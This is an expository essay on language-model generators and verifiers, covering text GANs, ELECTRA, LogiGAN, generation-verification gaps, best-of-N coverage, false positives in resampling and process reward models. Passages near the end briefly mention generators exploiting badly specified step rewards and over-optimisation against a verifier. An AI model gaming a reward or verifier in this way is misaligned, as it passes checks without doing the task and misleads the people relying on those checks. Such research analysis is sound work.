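*Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) argues that better engineering would not have changed the result much. For example, a very simple language model might pick each word independently. One could train it with a discriminator that detects, say, that "the" is more common in real text than in generated text, and then raise the model's probability of "the". After many rounds, the model's word frequencies would match those of real text, but counting the words in real text would have given the same frequencies directly.

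Their general result is that any discriminator that can tell generated samples from real ones can also be used to increase likelihood. Let $f(x)$ be a discriminator that returns values near 1 for samples that look fake, and let $a$ be its average on generated samples minus its average on real ones. Maximum likelihood minimises the model's average log-loss on the real data. Multiplying the model's probability for each $x$ by $e^{-a f(x)}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, reduces this loss by at least $a^2/2$.

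In the earlier example with 80% A, a discriminator could call every B a fake. B makes up 50% of the generated images but only 20% of the real ones, so $a$ is 0.3. The correction moves the generator from 50% A to 57% and lowers the log-loss from 0.693 to 0.614, a drop of 0.079 compared with the guaranteed 0.045. Further corrections move the generator towards 80% A, where this discriminator has no advantage.

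For whole texts, the rescaling would require summing over every possible text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this with a discriminator that compares the real next word with a generated one, so the sum covers only the vocabulary. The resulting procedure runs in polynomial time. The probability of a text is easy to calculate, but that of an image is not, so the indirect approach of using a discriminator can be worthwhile for images.

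The equivalence holds only if the generator is about as flexible as the discriminator. Suppose a model of people's ages can only spread probability evenly from 0 to some maximum. Maximum likelihood sets that maximum to 119, the age of the oldest person alive when the paper appeared, because any lower maximum would give that person's age zero probability. About 17% of the simulated population is then over 100, which is easy to spot as fake. Large neural networks are far more flexible than this, so the exception probably matters less for them. The theory predicts only that a text GAN will reach much the same result as an ordinary model by a less direct method. The evidence that text GANs write worse comes from experiments like those of Caccia and colleagues.

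### What survived in language models

Some language models use a generator and a discriminator without training them to compete. In *ELECTRA* (2020), the generator fills in hidden words in a sentence, and the discriminator decides whether each word is original or a replacement. If the sentence was "the judge read the verdict" and the generator put "wrote" in place of "read", the discriminator should flag "wrote". According to *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024), 15% of the words are hidden during training, and the generator is about a quarter of the discriminator's size.

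ELECTRA's generator learns by maximum likelihood and gets no reward for fooling the discriminator. The researchers also tried an adversarial version trained with reinforcement learning, which performed worse. After training, they discarded the generator and kept the discriminator because it had learned a lot about language from spotting replaced words. With a GAN, the reverse happens. GanLM, a later model, applied a similar idea to a system that writes text. Its discriminator learns to flag wrong words in the generator's output, and its generator learns to produce the correct sentence from a context that contains such errors.

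*LogiGAN* (Pi, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) applied the pairing to reasoning. The researchers searched a large collection of books for phrases such as "therefore" and "due to" and hid the statement that followed, which produced 3.14 million examples. In one example, Bob has made up his mind to lose weight, and the hidden statement is that he decides to go on a diet. The generator, the language model T5, learns to restore the original statement. It also proposes alternatives, and a search adds similar statements from the books. A verifier scores how well each candidate follows from the context, and the generator learns to assign higher probability to the candidates with high scores. Because this training compares the generator's probabilities with the verifier's scores, no gradient has to pass through the words themselves.

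Pi and colleagues discarded the verifier after training and tested the generator on 12 datasets that require reasoning about a text, where it beat plain T5 on all 12. Average accuracy on the six multiple-choice and classification datasets rose from 49.5% to 54.6% for the smaller of two model sizes and from 63.6% to 66.5% for the larger. The gains were smaller on the four datasets scored by overlap with a reference text, where the smaller model's average rose from 36.7 to 37.8.

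Much of the improvement came without the verifier. On seven of the datasets, training the generator only to restore the hidden statements raised the average score from 49.8 to 52.7, and the full method raised it to 54.6, so the adversarial part accounts for about 40% of the gain. Restoring randomly chosen sentences gave 50.1, so the choice of logical statements mattered. Pi and colleagues compared their models only with plain T5, and on development sets, which researchers often use to tune their methods, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

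### Resembling the data and being right

Bob could also decide to take up exercise, which follows from his resolution as well as a diet does. LogiGAN's basic objective nevertheless treats the author's statement as the positive example and the sampled alternatives as negative ones. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that a sampled statement need not be illogical, and their verifier's loss can count consistent alternatives as positive. But deciding which alternatives are consistent requires a logical judgement that the original text doesn't contain.

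An ordinary GAN does not make such a judgement, because the formula for the best discriminator contains only how often $x$ occurs in the data and how often the generator produces it. Suppose 80% of the training texts give a popular wrong answer, A, and the rest give the correct answer, B. If a generator always answered B, the best discriminator would give B a value of 0.17 and A a value of 1. Training would push the generator towards A until it gave that answer 80% of the time. Maximum likelihood training would lead to the same proportion.

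The discriminator's labels would have to record whether an answer is correct instead of where it came from, as they do for the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained on mathematics problems. Neither more data labeled by source nor a more powerful discriminator would help.

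## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

A verifier that judges correctness helps a generator only if it can spot wrong answers that the generator still produces. The usual reason to expect that it can comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One problem in NP is whether a large sudoku grid has a solution. A completed grid proves that it does, and a computer can check it by going over the rows, columns and blocks. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the completed grid, and most researchers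 believe that none exists. They believe more generally that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to check.

P ≠ NP is hard to generalise to other problems because it compares finding solutions with checking them only for problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition.

Outside that class, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. Writing a program that halts, or eventually stops, is trivial, since it can just print one word. But no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose someone submits a program that tests the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. To determine whether it halts, a verifier would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

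The generator has the easier job here because it can choose its own program, while the verifier has to judge any program it receives. A verifier can make the generator do more of the work by rejecting every program it can't follow and asking for a simpler one. It would then never accept a program that runs forever, though it would reject many that halt. Researchers disagree about how well this would work for overseeing AI systems whose training favours flaws that are hard to see.

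If a question has only one right answer, checking can't be much harder than answering, because a verifier can work out the answer and compare. But a verifier that does this may add little more than a second attempt by the generator. Complexity theory describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, whereas a language model is given particular problems of modest size, and its skill at checking depends on its training. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a model checks better than it answers.

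### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that comes from filtering a generator's answers by a verifier's judgement. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$,

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

$J(f)$ is the average quality of the generator's answers, usually the share that are correct. $f[w_g]$ is the same generator with each answer's probability multiplied by a weight that depends on the verifier's score, and the resulting probabilities rescaled so they sum to 1. In the simplest version, the weight is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Most experiments use the same model as generator and verifier.

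Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and, when it checks its own answers, accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 22 points over the original 60%. A model that starts at 99% can't gain more than one point, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain on that question. If every question in the example were alike, the relative gap would be 22/40, or 55%.

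The gap is positive whenever the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, even if it is less accurate as a judge than as a generator. Suppose it answers 90% of questions correctly, and accepts 70% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Only 70% of its judgements are right, yet keeping only the answers it accepts raises its accuracy from 90% to 95%. A positive gap therefore doesn't show that checking is easier than answering.

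Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The researchers tried several ways of getting a judgement, such as reading the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct", or asking it to reason and then give a score from 1 to 10.

On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every method, even though they answered some questions correctly. For larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training, at least when the model reasoned before scoring. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one set of results for four Qwen-2 models, judging by the probability of "Correct" gained 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points, in order of size. (The first of these belongs to one of the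 models that the paper describes as unable to improve, so the choice of method and threshold clearly matters.)

The researchers also paired different models. The gap grew when they used a stronger verifier with the same generator, and shrank when they used a stronger generator with the same verifier, presumably because the stronger generator's remaining errors were harder to detect. Using a small model to check a larger one sometimes did not help.

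The results depended as much on the task as on the model. The table shows results for Qwen-2 on trivia questions and 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, with model size in billions of parameters.

| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia: best gap reported | 0.04 points | 0.79 points | 0.28 points |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
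| Sudoku: gap | 0.04 points | −0.07 points | 17.0 points |

Complexity theory suggests that a sudoku should be much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model showed a large gap. Filtering roughly tripled its accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pre-training data included many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku grids, so the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to check them.

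The gap can also shrink with training. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size of model. The models became more accurate on a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer over many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers, so training gradually removed those answers.

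### Recognising facts and recalling them

Song and colleagues had expected the result on trivia, reasoning that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking its answer would add little. But people can often recognise a name they can't recall, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports that language models can too.

It is hard to tell how often a model has seen a real fact in training, so researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each and trained eight open models on them, two from each of four families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The models then had to produce the correct answer, confirm it when it was proposed, and reject a false one. The test questions never appeared in training.

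In the first phase, as the models learned the facts, every model could verify them before it could produce them. At one stage, some verified well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never fully closed for the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

In the second phase, the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' accuracy at producing the invented answers collapsed, while their accuracy at verifying them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, especially in the larger models, so the gap reopened.

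In the third phase, the researchers took models that had learned the original facts and trained them on paraphrases in which a new answer replaced the old one. The models soon produced only the new answer, but they accepted both when asked to verify them. The new training data contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. This is a serious weakness in a verifier, which will accept an outdated answer as readily as a current one.

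Davidson and colleagues found similar stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 by comparing facts that probably receive different amounts of coverage online. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The stage where the gap closes came at earlier dates for better-covered facts, and the lottery numbers never fully reached it.

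For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between producing scores and checking them. These figures aren't on the same scale, since a coin flip would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. Checking could still help settle an argument between two people who propose different scores, one of which is right. The model would accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and would otherwise accept both or neither.

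Davidson and colleagues argue that the earlier null result on trivia came from facts that the models had been trained on often enough for the gap to close. The largest Qwen-2 model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, which doesn't fit easily with this explanation. The average gap could still be small if the models had learned some of the facts thoroughly and had barely been trained on the rest, since neither kind would show much of a gap.

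A simpler explanation is that the verifiers judged different things. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers. A model that has mistakenly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will both give that answer and approve it, even if it reliably rejects Perth. Both results may be right, because Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could improve by selecting among their own answers.

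### Models that disagree with their own answers

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models acquire the ability to generate more readily than the ability to understand, whereas people usually find generating harder. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each given two versions of 13 language tasks. In one version, the model wrote an answer and crowdworkers judged whether it was correct. In the other, it had to choose the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 tasks, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them, and on seven tasks both did.

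When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it succeeded every time if the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases. A verifier that catches obvious errors may therefore miss most of the errors a good generator makes, since those are mostly subtle.

These models are now old. The paradox is only that models judge worse than people who can generate equally well, so models may still judge better than they generate. In the paper's image experiments, for example, models were less accurate than people at choosing the right picture, but more accurate at choosing than at generating.

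Models that contradict themselves pose a more direct challenge. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the small model Gemma-2-2B, whose most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but which answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Earlier work had checked only whether models approve their top answers. *RankAlign* instead scores each candidate answer on how likely the model is to produce it and how likely the model is to answer "Yes" when asked if it is correct, then measures how closely the two scores correlate.

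For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 for naming the category a thing belongs to and 0.58 for finding a substitute for a word in a sentence. Both scores tend to be higher for correct answers, which accounts for part of this agreement. Among correct answers alone, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.33.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the models to rank answers in the same order when verifying as when generating. The correlation between the two rankings rose by 0.32 on average across models and tasks, but greater consistency didn't always improve accuracy. On the word-substitution task, the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B's generator ranking at separating correct substitutes from incorrect ones fell from 78% to 51%.

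Some of the disagreement may also be harmless. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, observe that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can be equally correct answers to a question. A good verifier should accept both, but a good generator will use "heart attack" far more often because it is the more common phrase.

Their correction compares the probability of an answer when the model is asked for a correct one, $p_{\text{right}}$, with its probability when the model is asked for a wrong one, $p_{\text{wrong}}$. If $p_V$ is the model's probability that the answer is correct, a consistent model should satisfy

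$$\log\frac{p_V}{1 - p_V} = \log p_{\text{right}} - \log p_{\text{wrong}} + \log r,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the model's preference for that phrase is the same in both cases.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that "heart attack" is correct and 90% sure that "myocardial infarction" is correct. Whenever a phrase fits the request, the model chooses "heart attack" 60% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 5% of the time. When asked for a correct answer, it gives them with probabilities of 0.54 and 0.045. When asked for a wrong one, it gives them with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.005. Each phrase is 9 times as likely when the model is asked for a correct answer, which matches the model's odds of 0.9 to 0.1 that the phrase is correct. The model can therefore produce "heart attack" far more often while being equally sure of both phrases.

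A version that needs less computation replaces $p_{\text{wrong}}$ with the probability of the text without a question. On a task that required following detailed instructions, this raised the correlation between the two scores from 0.16 to 0.44 without training. On a coding task with a larger model, it lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while the full version raised it to 0.39.

They then used the corrected scores to train generators to agree with their own verifiers. On the coding task, the correlation reached 0.76. The chance that the generator's corrected score ranked a correct program above an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%, and the verifier did not get worse. But these tests used fixed sets of candidate answers, and the researchers did not show that the answers a model would give had improved.

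### Why learning a reward model first might help

Even if a finished model judges no better than it generates, judging may be easier to learn. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain a puzzling difference between two ways of training on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the generator directly to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The other method first trains a reward model on the same preferences, then uses its scores to train the generator on new answers of its own. The second method usually works better, even though the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't in the data.

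Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, both approaches lead to the same generator if the reward model and the generator can represent the same set of scoring functions. They also compared the two on summarising posts, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser. In the two-stage version, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the generator on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results, and the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

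Their explanation is that a good reward function is often simpler than a good generator, and that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check whether a route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a generator has to pick the right direction from every cell. Learning a simple reward model first narrows the search, because the second stage then considers only generators that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training has to search through all generators.

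Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the generator was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the generator, and a much larger one was no better. Swamy and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that additional samples simply make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results.

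If their explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than generating. To test this, they first limited summaries to two words, which leaves the generator almost no sequence of decisions to learn. The advantage shrank to about one point. They then returned to longer summaries but replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many of a summary's words appear, in order, in a reference summary written by a person. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would need access to the reference, and a generator with the same access could copy it. The two-stage method brought no improvement, although a little more direct training raised the score, so there was still room to improve.

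Both results fit the prediction, but each could have another explanation. Two-word summaries leave less room for one method to beat another. A reward model trained on ROUGE-L has no access to the reference summaries, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. The explanation also implies that the advantage should vanish with enough preference data, but the advantage stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount. They take this to mean that even the full dataset was far too small.

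## How much does a verifier gain by choosing among many answers?

Cobbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that best-of-N selection, in which the program keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, could help a lot. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and used it to compare two ways of improving GPT-3. One was fine-tuning, or further training on written solutions, after which the model gave a single answer to each test problem. The other added a verifier that chose among 100 answers. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

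"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" describes this gain as roughly equal to that from making a model 30 times larger. But the smaller system used more computation. A model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Writing 100 solutions and reading each one with the verifier takes about 200 passes through a 6-billion-parameter model, which is around seven times as much computation as one pass through a 175-billion-parameter model.

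The verifier did not help when there were few training problems, apparently because it memorised their answers before learning to recognise correct reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

They stopped training the generator after two passes through the data. With further training, its single answers kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 answers was right fell sharply. As with AlphaGo's policy networks, the generator that gave the best single answers was not the best source of candidates to choose from.

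### How coverage grows

The chance that at least one of N candidates is correct is the coverage, and it limits what any verifier can achieve by selection. If each candidate has an independent chance $p$ of being correct, then

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If a generator answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its coverage after $k$ attempts, the chance that at least one is correct, is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.05$, coverage is about 92% after 50 attempts. A language model's draws on the same question are independent, but $p$ varies widely between questions, so using an average $p$ in the formula gives the wrong coverage for a set of questions.

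In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a range of models. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If each attempt had a 0.02% chance of success on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them, so the successes must have come from a small group of problems. Models from the older Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 attempts.

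On most tasks, coverage $c$ rose smoothly with the number of attempts $k$, and Brown and colleagues could often describe it with the formula $c \approx \exp(a k^b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to the data. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt by GPT-4o (29.6% compared with 24.0%), at less than a third of the price. These models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that repeated attempts by a cheap model can be better value than one attempt by an expensive one.

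The results on software count a problem as solved if any attempt passes the project's own tests. Most mathematics problems have no such test at run time, and for these Brown and colleagues found a large gap between coverage and the share of problems for which a program could select a correct answer. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, they compared three ways of choosing among answers from Llama-3-8B: taking the most common final answer (majority voting), taking the answer a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

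| Llama-3-8B on MATH | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Best of the three selection methods | 40.5% | 41.4% |

Sampling another 9,900 answers per problem produced correct answers to many more problems, but voting and the reward model selected almost none of them. Voting favors common answers, so it can't find a rare correct one, though the reward model could have in principle.

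Coverage on mathematics problems can also include lucky guesses, because an attempt counts as correct if its final answer is right. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% coverage with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, and some of those successes were presumably guesses. Brown and colleagues examined 105 Llama-3-8B solutions to grade-school problems that had correct final answers, and found valid reasoning, which a good verifier could detect, in over 90% of them. They didn't report the same check for Pythia.

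### What happens when wrong answers pass

Suppose the generator is right 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are right, and the verifier accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong answers. So only 45 of the 140 accepted answers, or about 32%, are right.

Drawing more answers doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because accepted right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion. A program that keeps drawing until something passes will almost always return an answer, and that answer will be wrong about 68% of the time. If the false acceptance rate were 1% instead of 10%, an accepted answer would be right about 83% of the time. With the false acceptance rate still at 10%, accepting every right answer instead of 90% of them would raise that chance only from 32% to 34%.

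In general, if the verifier accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the odds that an accepted answer is right are

$$\frac{p}{1 - p} \times \frac{a}{f}.$$

The number of answers, $N$, doesn't appear in the result. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the verifier's chance of accepting one depends only on whether it is right. Real verifiers violate the second assumption because they accept some kinds of mistake far more often than others.

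In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed the original tests, then ran it on a much more thorough set of hidden tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It had passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

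Weaker models produced such false positives more often. For some of them, a program that had passed the original tests was still less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt. Those models therefore could not match GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited computation. Using the same tests to select programs and to grade them, as work on coding often does, would have hidden this problem.

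The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the formula above because, as Stroebl and colleagues explain, most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. Suppose half of the questions have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.01$, with the verifier from the first example. After one attempt at each question, about 12% of the accepted answers are wrong, since most are to easy questions. If the program keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer, half of the accepted answers are to hard questions, and about 46% of all accepted answers are wrong.

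A wrong answer that looks right may be worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. In the 5% example, it's better not to try at all if the penalty is more than about half the value of a right answer. With the 1% false acceptance rate, the limit is about 4.7 times that value.

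Their evidence comes from code and tests written by people, and false positives rose much more gradually for some models than for others, for no reason they could identify. The best number of attempts therefore depends a lot on the model. Ranking answers with a discriminator can also lead to over-optimisation, in which selecting for higher scores makes the chosen answers worse. Cobbe and colleagues found this beyond 400 solutions.

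### Labels for answers and labels for steps

Better training labels can reduce the verifier's false acceptance rate. A computer can often produce the labels for an outcome reward model automatically, but they don't show where a solution went wrong. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so learning that another one is wrong teaches the verifier little.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, instead hired people to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The labellers produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Most of these solutions had wrong final answers but high scores from the current verifier, and were chosen to expose its mistakes. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

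The generator and both verifiers were versions of GPT-4. When the process reward model chose from 1,860 solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right final answer. Its lead over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions, and the outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting. On the easiest problems, the outcome model became slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, which suggests that it scored some of the extra wrong solutions above correct ones.

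The two verifiers had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained the smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The verifiers trained on step labels still did clearly better. Part of the difference came from solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which labels based only on the final answer count as correct. Outcome labels from the large model, which marked such solutions as wrong, produced better verifiers than final-answer labels did.

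They also tested the large verifiers on exams that appeared after GPT-4's pre-training data had been compiled. Each method chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
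| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome reward model did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead came entirely from the AMC mathematics contests. There were few questions, but the process reward model came first on every exam.

The verifier still missed some subtle mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways for this to happen, one per colour, and the verifier accepted this. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag contains two balls of the colour she moved, and he can return either. There are therefore ten ways out of 30, and the answer is 1/3, not 1/6.

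Earlier work on grade-school problems had found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar results. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of step labelling, since their data suggest that a little step labelling works about as well as a lot of outcome labelling. Step labels are expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, also warns that badly specified step rewards are easier for a generator to exploit during training.

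However, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that a process reward model, which scores individual steps, doesn't necessarily need process supervision, which provides labels for those steps. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier already made a prediction after every token, although its labels came only from final answers. It ended up more accurate than a version that scored only complete solutions.

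### Filtering each step

A verifier that can judge individual steps can check a solution before it is complete. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. Only one complete solution in 1,024 will be right. If a perfect verifier checks each step before the generator continues, the generator needs an average of two attempts per step, or 20 in all.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verify to Amplify* that a learned verifier can produce this kind of improvement even when the generator has only a small chance of getting the next step right. They emphasise that a verifier's two kinds of error have different consequences. If it rejects a correct step, the generator can usually try again, but if it accepts a wrong one, everything that follows may build on the mistake.

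In the ten-step example, suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right steps and 5% of wrong ones. Each accepted step is then right about 95% of the time, and all ten are right about 58% of the time. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong steps, the chance that all ten are right would rise to about 90%. If it instead accepted every right step but still accepted 5% of wrong ones, that chance would rise only to 61%.

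The theory assumes that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. This is reasonable for algebra, but Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition doesn't require steps to make progress. A generator could therefore satisfy the verifier with an endless series of true but useless statements. The verifier's decisions also determine which partial solutions it sees next, and these may be unlike its training examples. Balcan and colleagues therefore train the verifier on the partial solutions its own decisions produce.

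### Verifiers that reason before they judge

The verifiers above read a solution and return numbers. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it can redo a calculation or try a counterexample. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) presents this as turning reward modelling into next-token prediction, which language models already do. The verifier can judge a solution several times, with different reasoning each time, and average the probabilities it assigns to a verdict such as "Yes".

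*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out that this approach uses more of a language model's abilities and provides reasons for each judgement. But writing those reasons takes many tokens, so a fair test must compare this approach with using the same computation to draw more answers and take a vote.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) ran this comparison with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, using a fine-tuned generative verifier that checked each solution 32 times. If a check is about as long as a solution, one checked solution takes as much computation as 33 unchecked ones, so the computation needed for 330 votes would produce only ten checked solutions. Voting did better when little computation was available, and the verifier needed eight times as much to match it. With 128 times as much computation as voting used for its best result, the verifier achieved a 3.8% improvement.

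Voting is hard to beat because it needs no verifier and works well when wrong answers are scattered. If 30% of a model's answers to a question are right and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 10%, a large enough vote will almost always succeed. But if only 5% are right and a common mistake leads 20% of them to the same wrong answer, a larger vote makes that answer more likely to win. Once the winning answer to every question has stopped changing, adding more votes can't improve the results. In this experiment, the verifier became worthwhile only after that point. A better verifier or a more efficient number of checks could make it worthwhile sooner.

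Process reward models that only return numbers need much less computation. Lightman and colleagues' model scored a whole solution in one pass, so choosing among 100 solutions took roughly twice as much computation as voting on them. Doubling the number of votes would probably not have closed the gap of nearly 12 points on the new exams, though the researchers didn't test this directly. A simple vote isn't possible for proofs, essays and most programs, because two good answers are rarely identical.

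### Combining several imperfect checks

Requiring an answer to pass several unreliable checks can lower the false acceptance rate. In the 5% example, suppose an answer must pass two independent checks, each of which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Together they accept 81% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 81% of the time instead of 32%. Adding a third such check raises the share of accepted answers that are right to 97%, but the three checks together reject 27% of right answers.

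The benefit of adding checks depends heavily on their errors being independent. If half of the wrong answers that pass one check contain a mistake that no check would detect, the false acceptance rate can't fall below 5%. An accepted answer then has at most a 51% chance of being right, however many checks it passes.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a method for combining weak verifiers into a stronger one. The paper fits curves to show how its results change with the number of answers. For an 8-billion-parameter generator on college-level questions, the curves level off at about 72% for majority voting, 84% for Weaver and 99% for coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Weaver closed a little under half of the gap between voting and coverage. On another set of questions, the curves give about 58% for voting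 with 100 answers, 68% for a naive ensemble of the verifiers and 69% for Weaver, so nearly all of Weaver's gain over voting came from using several verifiers rather than from its way of combining them.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposed rejecting a proof if any of several checks finds a mistake. If each of five independent checks has a 30% chance of finding a particular mistake, there is an 83% chance that at least one finds it, but only a 16% chance that a majority do. In the paper's experiments, the pessimistic rule improved steadily with more checks, while a majority vote among checks made almost no difference.

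In their best version, the verifier first reads the whole proof. If it finds no mistake, it examines each half closely, then each quarter, and so on. It drops a proof as soon as it finds a mistake, so it doesn't waste detailed checks on obvious failures. Three rounds require at most seven checks per proof.

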